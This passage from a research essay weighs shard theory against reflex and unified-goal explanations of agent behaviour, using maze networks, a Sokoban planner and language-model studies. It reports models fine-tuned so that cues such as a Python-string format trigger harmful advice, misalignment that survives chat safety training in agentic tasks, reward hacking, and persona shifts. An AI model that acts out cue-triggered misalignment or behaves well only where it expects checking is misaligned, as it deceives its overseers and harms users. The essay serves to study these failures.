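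An experimenter could use the same measure to help test for gating by calculating it for one aim in several contexts and measuring the agent's ability separately in each. A score that fell while ability stayed the same would suggest that the agent was pursuing the aim less. The experimenter couldn't tell from the score alone what the agent was doing instead.

A test of context can also keep the difficulty constant. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* reports that the model's moves were correct 97.3% of the time in 7 × 7 grids but only 78.7% in 15 × 15 grids. Someone comparing a small, familiar grid with a large, unfamiliar one could easily mistake this drop for a weaker desire to reach the goal. But rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. These changes alter how a grid looks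 without making it harder, so they are a good starting point for such a test.

The researchers also used grids with two equally short paths to the goal, one of which had a useless key on it. The model collected the key in 67.3% of its attempts. If the paths were otherwise equally attractive, it should have collected the key about half the time, and lack of skill can't explain the difference. But the result doesn't show whether the model was steering toward the key or had a reflex for moving toward keys. Telling these apart would require placing the key where the model could reach it only by first moving away from it.

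Controlling for belief can create a problem if each shard has a separate world model. The coding agent might know about the database when it is working in code but fail to use that knowledge in email because its test-passing shard is inactive there. An experimenter who excluded every case in which the agent seemed uninformed would also exclude this one. Putting the information in the email and asking the agent to repeat it partly solves this. If the agent can say where the expected answer is and could get it changed, but doesn't try, ignorance is no longer a good explanation.

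## What the maze-solving networks showed

Langosco and colleagues, who trained the CoinRun agent, also trained networks to guide a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. Mini and colleagues, a team Turner supervised, looked for context-dependent goals in the behaviour and internal workings of one of these networks.

The network has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters to every part of an image. Its input is an image of the whole maze from above, and it has no memory of earlier moves. The mouse always starts at the bottom left. In training, the cheese was always in the 5 × 5 area at the top right, and reaching the cheese earned 10 points and ended the episode. By the end of training, the mouse reached the cheese nearly every time.

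In the test mazes, the cheese could be anywhere. Sometimes the mouse went to it, and sometimes it went to the top-right corner instead. The mazes have no loops, so there is only one direct path to the cheese and one to the corner. The square where these paths separate is the *decision square*. If the cheese is on the way to the corner, there is no decision square, and the mouse's route is no evidence of what it prefers.

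Neither aim alone can explain this behaviour. A mouse that cared only about the corner would often have missed the cheese in training, and one that cared only about cheese and could find its way there would not pass it by in the test. Simple reflexes don't work well either, because the walls are different in every maze and a mouse that only pressed up and right would keep running into dead ends.

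### Forecasts made in advance

Before publishing their results, Turner's team described the network and asked readers to predict what they had found. One question asked whether the network had a single objective that it planned toward, several goals that context activated, or something weirder than either. One respondent gave 10% to a single objective, 40% to several goals and 50% to something weirder. Another gave 10%, 20% and 70%. A third gave 0.5% to a single objective and 99% to something weirder, and said that the answer for several goals depended on the definition.

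The team also asked forecasters whether it would conclude that the network contained one part that pursued cheese and another that pursued the corner. The question didn't specify which results would count as which answer, and the third forecaster replied, "conclude what you want%". These forecasts are therefore only a weak test of shard theory.

One person gave a 70% chance that the mouse would be more likely to take cheese that was closer in a straight line, after controlling for the other distances. They gave 73% for cheese fewer steps away and 90% for cheese closer to the top-right corner. Before the project began, Turner had proposed testing the effect of straight-line distance because shard theory led him to expect it.

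"Something weirder" also has some support. The mouse often heads for a spot well short of the corner. In their first post on the network, Mini and colleagues admit that they had expected a cheese goal and a corner goal, and so dismissed other behaviour as exceptions.

### Predicting the choice from three distances

Mini and colleagues ran the network in 10,000 mazes to find out what affects the mouse's choice. They discarded those with no decision square and those with cheese in the training area, which left 5,239. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of these, so anyone who always guessed "cheese" would be right that often.

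They then used *logistic regression*, which finds the weights that best predict a yes-or-no result:

P(cheese) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b₀ + b₁d₁ + b₂d₂ + b₃d₃)))

Here d₁ is the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner, d₂ is the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, and d₃ is the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese. All three had negative weights, so the mouse was less likely to reach the cheese as each distance grew. Together they predicted whether the mouse would reach the cheese in new mazes with 82.4% accuracy.

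Leaving out one or more of the distances gives an idea of how much each contributes.

| Distances used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All three | 82.4% |
| Without steps to the cheese | 81.9% |
| Without straight-line distance to the cheese | 81.7% |
| Without the cheese's distance from the corner | 75.9% |
| Only the cheese's distance from the corner | 77.3% |
| None (always guess "cheese") | 71.4% |

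The cheese's distance from the corner matters most. In an example from Mini and colleagues, the mouse detours four squares for cheese near the corner but won't detour two squares for cheese farther from the corner.

The team argues that training rewarded moves toward cheese near both the mouse and the corner, so the cheese-shard is most active when a new maze resembles those situations. This explanation fits the results, and the forecasts suggest the team didn't just come up with it afterward. But a mouse with a fixed ranking of outcomes would also choose predictably, based on how far away each outcome was.

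### Does straight-line distance matter?

The best argument against a fixed ranking depends on the difference between straight-line distance and number of steps. Suppose a mouse values cheese at 10 and the corner at 12, and each step reduces either value by 5%. Cheese 6 steps away is worth 10 × 0.95⁶, or about 7.4, and a corner 12 steps away is worth 12 × 0.95¹², or about 6.5, so the mouse goes for the cheese. The result is the same whether the 6 steps run down a straight corridor or around a wall to a square right beside the mouse. If the mouse is more likely to go for cheese that is closer in a straight line, even when the number of steps is the same, this simple account is wrong.

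The evidence that straight-line distance matters is weak, though. Cheese that is close in a straight line is usually only a few steps away too, and the correlation between the two distances is 0.886, so their effects are hard to separate. Leaving out both reduces accuracy by 5.1 percentage points, but leaving out only one reduces it by less than a point, because the remaining distance largely replaces the missing one. Leaving out straight-line distance reduces accuracy by 0.7 points, or about 7 mazes in a test set of roughly 1,050.

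In *Behavioural statistics for a maze-solving agent*, Peli Grietzer and Alex Turner (2023) repeated the analysis on another 10,000 runs. This time, leaving out straight-line distance did not reduce accuracy, though their other main results replicated. They call their evidence for an effect of straight-line distance weak and their methods "non-rigorous", and Turner regretted making the effect a headline result in the first post.

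In the main text of the paper that followed in October 2023, Mini and colleagues are more confident, writing that the network's pursuit of its goal is "*perceptually activated* by visual proximity to cheese". They are more cautious about straight-line distance in an appendix, which also covers 12 other networks that Langosco's group had trained with larger or smaller cheese areas. The weight on straight-line distance was negative in nine of the 13 networks, zero in three and positive in one. The weights on the other two distances were negative in every network. Each of these analyses used only about 550 mazes, so a small effect could easily have gone undetected.

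Grietzer and Turner ran a direct experiment, which is more convincing than more regressions would be. They edited mazes by hand to lengthen the path to the cheese while keeping all the straight-line distances the same, and the mouse reliably became less likely to head for the cheese. They also tried to change how close the cheese looked without changing the path, but such mazes are harder to make, and the results were mixed.

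Even a real effect of straight-line distance would have more than one explanation. Convolutional layers pass information only between neighbouring parts of the image, so routes to nearby cheese may be easier for the network to compute. The mouse would then miss distant cheese because it was less able to find it, even if it valued cheese equally at any distance.

The other two effects are better established, but a fixed set of values might explain them. Grietzer and Turner suggest modeling the mouse as an agent that gains a little value every turn from being near the corner, gains a fixed amount from the cheese, discounts the future, and doesn't know that reaching the cheese ends the episode. Such a mouse would give up little to fetch cheese near the corner, because it would stay close to the corner throughout. It would give up more to fetch cheese that is far from the corner or many steps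 away. They doubt that this model would predict the mouse's choices well, but say it deserves a fair test.

They also suspect that the mouse's priorities change as it moves through a maze, which would be better evidence for shards. Each maze has only one decision square, so choices there can't show such a change. The team's plots of what the network would do from every square are more useful. In one maze, the mouse heads for the corner from only three squares above the cheese. To show that its priorities had changed, the team would need to find it pursuing the cheese from one square and abandoning it at the next, in a way that a fixed set of values couldn't explain.

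### Moving the cheese inside the network

Mini and colleagues also looked for the cheese goal inside the network. About halfway through, its activity consists of 32,768 numbers, or *activations*, arranged in 128 *channels*. Each channel is a 16 × 16 grid that corresponds roughly to a map of the maze. In 11 channels, the positive values followed the cheese when the researchers moved it.

To test what these channels do, the researchers ran the network on a different maze and copied the values of the 11 channels into a run on the original maze. If the channels only represent where the cheese is, values from a maze with cheese in the same place should change nothing. Across 200 mazes, such values changed the network's most likely move at the decision square in 11% of cases, compared with 40% for values from a maze with cheese somewhere else.

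The channels therefore carry mainly, but not only, the cheese's location. The difference is smaller when averaged over every square in the maze. Values from a maze with the cheese elsewhere changed the probabilities of the mouse's moves by an average of 1.26%, compared with 0.88% for values from a maze with the cheese in the same place. Mini and colleagues say that this was weaker than Turner had expected, but an average over all squares can hide large changes at a few important ones.

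Next, they set a single activation in one of these channels, number 55, to a large positive value. The mouse often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. This worked best for places near the usual path to the top right. Turner roughly estimated that editing about 11 activations could send the mouse to the top left 50% of the time, but to the bottom right only about 14%. Moving the real cheese worked better than these edits, so the network probably has other ways of tracking it.

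The network seems to respond to the edited location much like real cheese, since the mouse sometimes ignores both. This matters for shard theory because it would mean that the mouse passes up distant cheese mostly due to how the rest of the network uses the location.

Another edit made the mouse ignore the cheese. The researchers recorded the network's activity with and without cheese while the mouse was on its starting square, then subtracted the difference throughout the run. In 100 mazes, this greatly reduced the probability of turning toward the cheese at the decision square. Adding the difference had no effect. The same subtraction worked in other mazes, but only if their cheese was within about two squares of the original position.

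### Belief or desire?

The first post said that these edits had modified the network's goals. A commenter on the post by Mini and colleagues asked why channel 55 should count as part of the mouse's motivation to seek cheese and not simply as its belief about where the cheese is. If you convince someone that her keys are in the kitchen, she will look there, but you haven't changed what she wants.

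The subtraction experiment fits this reading well. If it had weakened a general desire for cheese, it should have worked wherever the cheese was, and adding the difference might have made the mouse more eager to reach it. An edit that hides cheese at one spot would have no effect elsewhere, and reversing it would do little for a mouse that could already see the cheese. Mini and colleagues also conclude that the subtraction probably stops the network from seeing cheese at that location, although in a few mazes the mouse behaved differently than it did with no cheese present.

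Turner replied that any motivation ultimately consists of simple computations that aren't motivations themselves. By "cheese-seeking motivation" he meant whatever part of the network draws the mouse toward a target that normally follows the cheese, so changing where the mouse thinks the cheese is would be one way to change it. This definition is coherent, but under it the experiment can't distinguish shards from a unified goal. In the formula for an outcome-steering agent, moving the believed location of the cheese changes P, the predicted results of each action, but not V, the value of the cheese, so a mouse with a unified goal would change direction too.

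Grietzer's more promising reply was that several channels track the cheese, but each seems to encourage the mouse to pursue it under slightly different conditions. Editing channel 42, for instance, affected the mouse only in certain parts of the maze. If one channel makes the mouse seek cheese near the corner and another makes it seek cheese nearby, they would be much like the subshards in Pope and Turner's theory. But the team did not yet understand how the rest of the network uses these channels, and could not reliably steer the mouse with channel 42.

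The best candidate for an edited desire is the desire to reach the maze's top-right corner. Mini and colleagues altered mazes so that the mouse could reach a point higher up at the top right, and recorded how this changed the network's activity. Adding that change in ordinary mazes made the mouse more likely to head for the corner. They think this may be because the change raises the priority of going there, but it could equally make the network represent the corner as easier to reach or farther up. Subtracting the change should have reduced a desire for the corner, but it did not make the mouse less likely to go there.

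To separate the two, an experimenter could look for an edit that changes how long a route to the corner the mouse will give up for the same cheese, while the network still correctly represents where the cheese and the corner are.

### Channels that point the way

*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, a follow-up from July 2023, examines the last convolutional layer of the same network. It compares two mazes that differ by one wall, so that the way to the cheese is up in one and right in the other. Channel 121 was much more active when the way was up. Other channels were more active for other directions.

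This is a small version of a route change, and the network responds to it without further training. A reflex tied to the cheese's position would not switch direction because of a wall. But the result doesn't show that the network predicts what each move will lead to, since its filters might recognise dead ends without simulating moves.

When the cheese was in the training area, strong activity in channel 121 almost always meant that the way to the cheese was up. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse still went up in 95% of the mazes where the channel was strongly active, but this usually led away from the cheese. In 1,000 mazes with cheese at the bottom right, editing the channel raised the mouse's success rate in finding the cheese from 40% to 52%.

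The follow-up proposes that many such components push for particular moves, some toward the cheese and some toward the corner, and that the strongest combined push wins. A commenter pointed out that this is essentially shard theory. But this account would also fit a mouse that always wants cheese and has unreliable components for finding it. In unfamiliar mazes, these components might point toward the corner because that was the way to the cheese in training.

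### How far the cheese's influence reaches

In 2024, another researcher tested the same network in mazes without inner walls. With no cheese, the mouse headed for the top right only when it was near an edge or a corner. In the middle, it had no clear preferred direction, which is hard to reconcile with a constant desire for the top-right corner. Adding cheese changed the mouse's direction when it was near the cheese but had little effect farther away.

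The researcher also trained simple classifiers to detect from the network's activity whether a maze contained cheese. They were almost perfect at most layers and about 90% accurate at the layer that determines the move, even though the tests included positions where the cheese barely affected the mouse. In the later layers, cheese changed the network's activity much less once the mouse was about four squares away diagonally.

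The network seems to register the cheese everywhere but pursue it only nearby, as shard theory predicts, but the evidence has other possible explanations. A classifier can find information that the network itself never uses. Without walls, cheese that is farther away in a straight line is generally more steps away too, so discounting could also explain why distant cheese has less influence. An empty maze is so unlike the training mazes that aimless movement in the middle may just be a failure of skill.

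### Other networks

The mouse learns to pursue cheese only if its training is varied enough. Mini and colleagues report that networks trained with cheese only in the top-right square, or in the 2 × 2 area there, did not pursue it outside the top-right 5 × 5 area. Turner says that even a network trained with cheese in a 15 × 15 area sometimes went to the corner instead. He adds that the team's own networks behaved similarly to Langosco's, but a critic who suggested repeating the work with DreamerV3, a more advanced learning algorithm, expected it to find the cheese more often.

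*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tests more directly whether agents in such games are incompetent or pursuing the wrong thing. In one of its games, a mouse collects keys to open chests. The test levels have at most three chests within reach, so a fourth key is useless. The number of keys that low-scoring mice carried suggests that they could still collect keys and gave them too much priority.

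The largest recent study of maze agents favours a single ranking. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 new agents to find objects such as a red cross or a black ring, 12 on one object each and 96 on two objects, one after the other. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first, with 100 attempts for each of 276 pairs.

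Each object received one score per agent, and the difference between two objects' scores was used to predict the agent's choices. A 2-point difference means the agent is predicted to choose the higher-scoring object about 88% of the time. Scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 89.7% of the remaining pairs. An object's value therefore didn't depend much on what else was in the maze, which rules out one kind of gating.

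Brown and Young's result doesn't rule out the kind of context dependence that Mini and colleagues reported, because it combines 100 mazes for each pair of objects. If an agent preferred whichever object was closer to a corner, that preference would mostly average out. A similar average for the cheese network would hide all three of its distance effects.

Brown and Young's results on learning fit shard theory better. Agents that had learned to find one object kept valuing its colour and shape after training on another. If the two objects shared a feature, that feature gained value and the agent learned to value the new object's other feature less. Brown and Young can predict much of this by treating an object's value as the sum of separate values for its colour and shape. So separate rewards can leave an agent with several values that still add up to one ranking.

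None of these maze studies shows a network working out the consequences of its moves. The clearest evidence of a network doing so comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game where the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them back, so a careless push can make a level unsolvable. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) found that a network trained on the game represents a plan that predicts its moves about 50 steps ahead.

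*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains much of how the network makes these plans. Some channels mark the direction in which a box will later move from each square. The network extends these paths one square at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, using filters that encode how each move changes a position. When a path meets an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase the last few steps, so that an alternative can form.

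Editing the channels that represent box and player movements changed the network's next move as intended in 88.1% of attempts. Wiping the stored contents of 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced the network's solve rate by 41.3%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 channels that don't represent paths. The researchers found similar channels and filters in four other networks.

This network learned from reward alone, with no separate prediction training and no built-in planner. Reward can therefore produce a network that uses a partial world model to choose moves, at least if the network has memory and several rounds of computation per move. The cheese network has neither. But training rewarded the box-pushing network only for getting boxes onto targets, so it had no second aim that a change of context might have activated.

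## Evidence from language models

The box-pushing network had only one aim to learn, but language models could have learned many. Their developers train them on almost every kind of text and then *fine-tune* them, adjusting the weights further with examples of good answers or with rewards. An experimenter can change a model's context just by rewording the prompt, while the weights stay fixed, so researchers have collected a good deal of evidence that context changes what language models do. They have much less evidence on whether a value, once a context has activated it, steers the model toward an outcome.

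### Harmful answers on cue

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then misbehaved in conversations unrelated to code, for instance by praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. One proposed remedy is to mix the harmful examples with harmless ones. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) found that this can hide the problem without removing it.

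In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on recipes. One in five was for a fish dish and contained a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The researchers then asked the model questions in matched pairs. When the user was bored on a road trip, the model never gave a misaligned answer, but when the user was bored on a fishing trip, it gave one 8.7% of the time. Asking how to make a quick buck produced no misaligned answers, while asking how to make one in the maritime industry produced them 4.3% of the time.

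Another experiment trained GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful chat. The cue was an instruction to fill in a template and give the answer as a Python string, which has no harmful content. When insecure code made up 20% of the training data, the model gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time with this instruction in the prompt and less than 0.4% of the time without it. Dubiński and colleagues call this *conditional misalignment* and found it after several kinds of training.

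| Model and training | Cue in the prompt | Misaligned with cue | Without cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code | Python string | 22.3% | Under 0.4% |
| GPT-4o, 90% insecure code | Python string | 25.0% | Under 0.4% |
| GPT-4.1, 20% insecure code | Python string | 31.2% | Under 2.1% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | Python string | 0.41% | Near 0% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code that users requested for teaching | Preparing a class | 7.1% | Near 0% |

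This is good evidence of gating. The code experiment is the cleaner of the two because the questions stay the same and only the answer format changes. Without the harmful training, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers in that format. A constant malicious goal explains the results poorly, since a model with such a goal would have little reason to limit its bad advice to fishing trips and Python strings.

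But the results don't show that anything in the model steers toward an outcome. The model only had to write an answer, and a learned link from code-like prompts to malicious-sounding text would be enough to produce it. The experiments didn't block the model's usual way of doing harm, so they couldn't test whether it would find another. The model was also trained to imitate examples, whereas Pope and Turner's theory is about reward.

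### Well behaved in chat

Dubiński and colleagues also discuss an experiment that did use reward. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied models that had learned to cheat for reward during reinforcement learning and had become more broadly misaligned as a result. They then gave the models safety training on chat-like prompts. The misaligned behaviour disappeared in chat tests but persisted in *agentic* tasks, where a model takes a series of actions, such as editing code. On some of these tests, up to 70% of the original misalignment remained.

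A simple explanation from shard theory is that the safety training strengthened good behaviour in chat and left whatever had been strengthened in agentic work mostly unchanged. Reflexes would produce the same result, though, because the safety training would have replaced only those that chat prompts trigger.

A unified goal can also explain the pattern if the model learned that its trainers penalise bad behaviour in chat. It would then behave well in chat to avoid the penalty, and pursue its goal where it expected no penalty. An experimenter could test this by making it equally obvious in chat and in agentic tasks that someone will check the model's behaviour. If the model still behaved differently in the two settings, it would be less likely that it was hiding its goal in chat.

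### Formatting and tags

Ordinary training can leave models responding to very strange cues. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 whether 5 + 8 = 13. It replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5 + 8 = 13. The model evidently had the right answer, but something about the question triggered a denial.

Murray and colleagues built one program to search for such failures and another to trace them to training data. They used the second on Tülu 3, a model whose training data is all public. When a question uses formal words, Tülu 3 sometimes writes code that nobody asked for. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in its training data, and 85% of those uses come from a single set of programming exercises.

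Another set of examples taught Tülu 3 to reject false premises, such as the idea that James Watt invented the airplane. About 250 of them were questions about who invented what. The model also learned to reject true statements in the same form, and denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. When the researchers trained new models with fewer of these examples, or added questions with true premises, the false denials became less common. This makes it much more likely that the examples caused the denials.

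Reward doesn't necessarily remove such cues. In one of Tülu 3's mathematics datasets, many questions contained LaTeX, a notation for formulas, and many answers used the Python package SymPy. The finished model can't run Python, so it sometimes makes up the output. Adding LaTeX to other mathematics questions, without changing their meaning, increased its use of SymPy by 50% and reduced its accuracy. This happened even after reinforcement learning that rewarded correct mathematics answers.

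These cases look like reflexes. A model that was steering toward a correct answer would not deny a sum it had just worked out, or invent the output of a program it couldn't run. The cases also show how narrow a triggering context can be. But Murray and colleagues tested only single replies, which give little chance to see a model adjust its actions when something goes wrong.

In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used reward to create a similar cue. They trained a small language model on 500 factual questions and 500 mathematics problems, rewarding it for correct answers. The model could search the web or run Python. In one version, every factual question came with a meaningless tag that looked like an entry in a web index. After training, the model searched the web on 0.9% of simple mathematics problems without the tag and 40.1% of the same problems with it. The searches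 didn't improve its accuracy, which was 83.0% with the tag and 84.4% without.

This is some of the best evidence that reward can give a language model a reflex. The tag carried no information about whether the model needed to search. Adding a penalty for unnecessary searches to the reward almost eliminated the effect.

But the tag's meaning also mattered. When the researchers put a header from a Python notebook on the factual questions instead, the header increased searches on mathematics problems by at most 3.5 percentage points. If reward linked whatever text was present to the action that followed, the header should have worked about as well as the tag. The model may have taken the web-index tag as a hint that there was something useful to find, in which case it was searching because of a mistaken belief. Each version of the experiment used only one training run, so some of the differences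 could be due to chance.

A related problem arises when the correct answer in training is always option A. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) uses the term *goal misgeneralization* for models that keep choosing by position when the correct answer moves. But a reflex for picking A would produce the same choices as a goal of picking A. To tell them apart, an experimenter would have to change what the model must do to select the first option.

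### Good advice in the wrong place

A model can also carry an acceptable behaviour into a context where it is harmful. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, fine-tuned four small models on advice that was appropriate in its original context. One set of 1,000 answers recommended keeping or sharing research data so that others could check the results. After training on this set, the models also recommended keeping or sharing data when doing so would violate users' privacy. The rate of misaligned answers to privacy questions rose from 0.2–2.4% to 11.9–31.2%, depending on the model.

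The effect was larger when the training answers recommended choosing farm animals by sex. Between 29.2% and 51.1% of the models' answers to questions about equality between people were then misaligned, compared with at most 3.4% before. Most of the misalignment was limited to the matching subject. One model trained on the animal examples gave misaligned answers to 34.4% of equality questions but only 3.8% of privacy questions.

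On its own, this narrowness is weak evidence for values that switch on and off. A model that had learned to always recommend keeping data would still show this mainly on questions about data. The fish and code experiments are stronger evidence, because models gave different answers to the same question depending on the cue.

Context confusion gives further evidence about what counts as a context. Rewording the privacy questions to share as few words as possible with the training examples reduced the effect but didn't eliminate it. Bakman and colleagues found that the original models already represented the training questions and the privacy questions in similar ways. Fine-tuning then shifted both sets of representations in a similar direction, and moving a question's representation in that direction was enough to trigger the misaligned behaviour. The computation that produces the advice therefore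 receives much the same input in two situations that a person would see as different.

The best remedy also depended on context. Adding good answers to privacy questions reduced the privacy problem, but adding as many as 4,000 general safety examples didn't reliably do so. Shard theory would predict this if general safety training mostly strengthens values that privacy questions don't activate. A reflex account predicts it too, since training would link new responses only to the cues in the new examples.

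### The useless key

Evidence of steering requires a task in which the model has to get somewhere, such as the grids in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. The agent did about as well in rotated and reflected grids as in the originals, so it wasn't relying on a habit of going up or right. But a reflex for moving toward the goal symbol would also work in those grids, and would fail only when a wall was in the way.

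The experiments with keys are more informative. The agent always fetched the key when a locked door blocked its way, but when the researchers removed the door, it picked up the useless key in only 17 of 100 runs. So it fetched the key mostly when it needed it, as we would expect of an agent that steers toward the goal. This isn't conclusive, because the prompt told the agent to get the key first if a door blocked its path, and the agent may have just followed that rule.

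The prompt also gave the agent its goal. The agent's success shows that a language model can pursue an aim described in its prompt, but shard theory is about aims a model acquires through training. The useless key is more relevant because the instructions were to take as few steps as possible and gave the key no value.

When the agent made a non-optimal move in these grids, it moved toward the key 75% of the time. Such moves made up only about 3% of all moves, and some would have gone toward the key by chance. The researchers didn't run the same grids without the key, so it is unclear how much of the 75%, or of the 17%, the key caused. They did make this comparison in their grids with two equally short paths, where the agent reached the goal in 71.4% of runs with the key and 75.5% without it. With about 100 runs of each kind, that gap could easily be chance. The better evidence from those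 grids is that the agent usually took the path with the key.

If the pull is real, it has at least three possible explanations. The agent may have a reflex to move toward the key symbol. The game-like prompt may activate a shard that values keys. Or the agent may have misunderstood the task. The prompt explained how keys and doors work even when there was no door, and it included an example grid with both. The researchers also set the model to reason only briefly, so it may sometimes have concluded that it needed the key.

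The misunderstanding can't have happened in every run, because the agent would then have fetched the key nearly every time, as it did when there was a door. It could still have happened in some runs, since the model's reasoning varies between runs. Three changes to the experiment would help distinguish the explanations.

| Explanation | Agent is told the key opens nothing, and can repeat this | Only route to the key first leads away from it | Same grid, described as an office and not like a game |
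|---|---|---|---|
| Reflex toward the symbol | Still moves toward the key | Gets stuck | Still moves toward the key |
| Shard for keys in games | Still fetches the key | Finds the route | Mostly ignores the key |
| Misunderstanding | Ignores the key | Finds the route if it thinks it needs the key | Depends on whether it still thinks it needs the key |

Even if the agent passed the first two tests as a shard would, we would still need its training record to show that keys matter most to it in contexts like those where training strengthened their pull. The researchers only conjecture that the pull comes from associations with games, and they didn't trace it to any training examples. Murray and colleagues did this kind of tracing for formatting cues, so it is possible when developers publish their data.

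### Testing both halves at once

The fish and code experiments varied the cue but not the route to an outcome. The experiments with keys varied whether the key was useful but kept the same game-like setting. A small change to Yang and colleagues' experiment could test both. Suppose that after training, the web search stops working and a second tool, which the model has never used, returns the same results. The prompt explains this, and the experimenter checks that the model can say which tool works.

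A model with a reflex would call the dead search tool when the tag appeared. A model that had come to value looking things up when the tag is present would switch to the new tool, and would use it much less often without the tag. A model whose only aim was a correct answer would use neither tool on a simple mathematics problem, unless it believed that the tag meant there was something useful to find. The experimenter could test for this belief by telling the model that the tag is meaningless.

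Schulz and Scheuber designed a devaluation experiment for a language model agent but didn't run it. They think such a test could work because in an earlier study GPT-3, a much older model, showed signs of planning in a choice task presented as text.

A language model might keep responding for a worthless outcome after long training by reward because its training text describes people and rats that do so. Schulz and Scheuber address this with a *told copy*, the same model without the training by reward but with a written account of that training in its prompt. If the told copy shows the same pattern, the account alone was enough to produce it, and the experiment can't show that reward created a habit. The experimenter also has to check on another task that the copy can use such an account.

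They place more weight on a second step, silencing the part of the network that links the cue directly to the response. If an overly strong habit was keeping the agent from adjusting to the devaluation, silencing this link should make it adjust. Text about habits can't explain that result, because the agent reads the same prompt before and after the link is silenced. But the method works only if researchers can find the link and separate it from whatever the agent uses to predict outcomes.

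The experimenter could also test gating by comparing the agent's trade-offs inside and outside its training setting, with the outcome valued and devalued in each.

### One value or a whole character?

Language models raise a possibility other than shards, reflexes and unified goals, which is that a cue changes which character the model is playing. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that models learn to simulate many characters, or *personas*, by predicting text that people have written. Later training selects and refines one of them, the helpful assistant. On this view, each training example is evidence about what sort of character the assistant is. Someone who secretly puts security holes in code is more likely to be malicious in other ways, so training on insecure code makes the assistant more malicious in general.

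This explains why the misbehaviour is so broad. In Dubiński and colleagues' experiment, the code format produced harmful advice, extreme opinions and deception on subjects unrelated to code. There is no obvious reason why a shard for writing insecure code would affect any of these. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that their models learn "conditional personas" that depend on small details of the prompt.

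One of their experiments comes close to showing a change of character directly. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on about 3,000 ordinary answers and 90 that fit Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. The 90 answers all used an unusual format, and the training included an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. They then used this format to ask the models their name. With the instruction, the models answered "Hitler" almost every time, while most rarely or never did so without it. Telling them never to adopt an unexpected character also produced the answer at a substantial rate, so the cue seems to work partly through its wording rather than its meaning.

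However, the change of character was incomplete. The instruction raised the rate of misaligned answers to other questions only from 6% to 13%. Either the model's values changed much less than its name did, or the questions gave the character few chances to reveal its values.

The formula that adds up shards can also describe personas. Each *v* would then stand for everything one character cares about, and each *g* for how strongly the context activates that character. A persona may also have its own beliefs and style, so a change of persona can alter the predictions *P* as well as the values. To tell shards from personas, an experiment therefore has to measure several unrelated traits, rather than only one kind of choice, and see whether they change together.

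For example, suppose a cue activates a malicious character in 20% of conversations. That character lies in 50% of its conversations and, independently, insults the user in 80%, while the normal assistant does neither. Lies will then appear in 10% of all conversations, insults in 16%, and both in 8%. If the cue instead activates two separate values independently, with the same overall rates of lies and insults, both will appear in only 1.6% of conversations. If the values tend to become active together, the rate of both would be between 1.6% and 8%, and a large enough group of such values would be hard to distinguish from a character.

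Some results don't fit the idea of a single switch between characters. When Dubiński and colleagues increased the share of insecure code in the training data, misaligned answers in the code format became more common overall. On some questions, though, they peaked at an intermediate share. This pattern held when the researchers trained six models at each of three shares. If extra insecure code only made one malicious character more likely, the rate should have risen on every question. But the character itself may have changed with the mixture, which would be harder to rule out.

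The effects of context confusion and formatting cues also look too narrow to come from a change of character. A model that recommends keeping users' data but gives normal answers about physical safety seems to have carried over one piece of advice. LaTeX makes Tülu 3 use SymPy, with no sign of other changes in the assistant, although Murray and colleagues weren't looking for any. Different cues may well work in different ways.

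*Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) applies the broader kind of measurement to good behaviour. The researchers fine-tuned models on narrow safety topics, such as harassment, and found that the models also became safer on topics the training had not covered. How well the training generalised differed significantly between models. The researchers also compared each model with a profile of the character described in its training principles, including traits such as following moral rules and deferring to others. Comparing a model with the same profile, with and without a cue, could show whether the cue changes the model's whole character.

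Researchers can also look for the character inside the network. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang et al. (2026) compared models' internal activity before and after harmful fine-tuning and found several patterns that they associate with misaligned personas. One, which they call a toxic persona, controlled emergent misalignment most strongly. If the persona explanation holds for a conditionally misaligned model, the code format should activate a pattern like this, and suppressing it should stop the harmful answers across all subjects. If some harmful answers remain, that pattern can't be the only cause.

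Schulz and Scheuber suggest a simpler check, which is to take a copy of the model without the harmful training and tell it to play the malicious character. If the copy doesn't behave like the trained model, the character alone doesn't explain the change.

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes a third possibility, *persona-model collapse*, in which harmful training damages the model's ability to keep its characters distinct. The assistant's behaviour could then change without any one malicious character taking over. The proposed test is to repeat the harmful fine-tuning while also training the model to answer questionnaires in character as it did before. If the assistant still becomes malicious while the other characters stay distinct, the collapse wasn't necessary for that change.

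## Whether the middle view can be proved wrong

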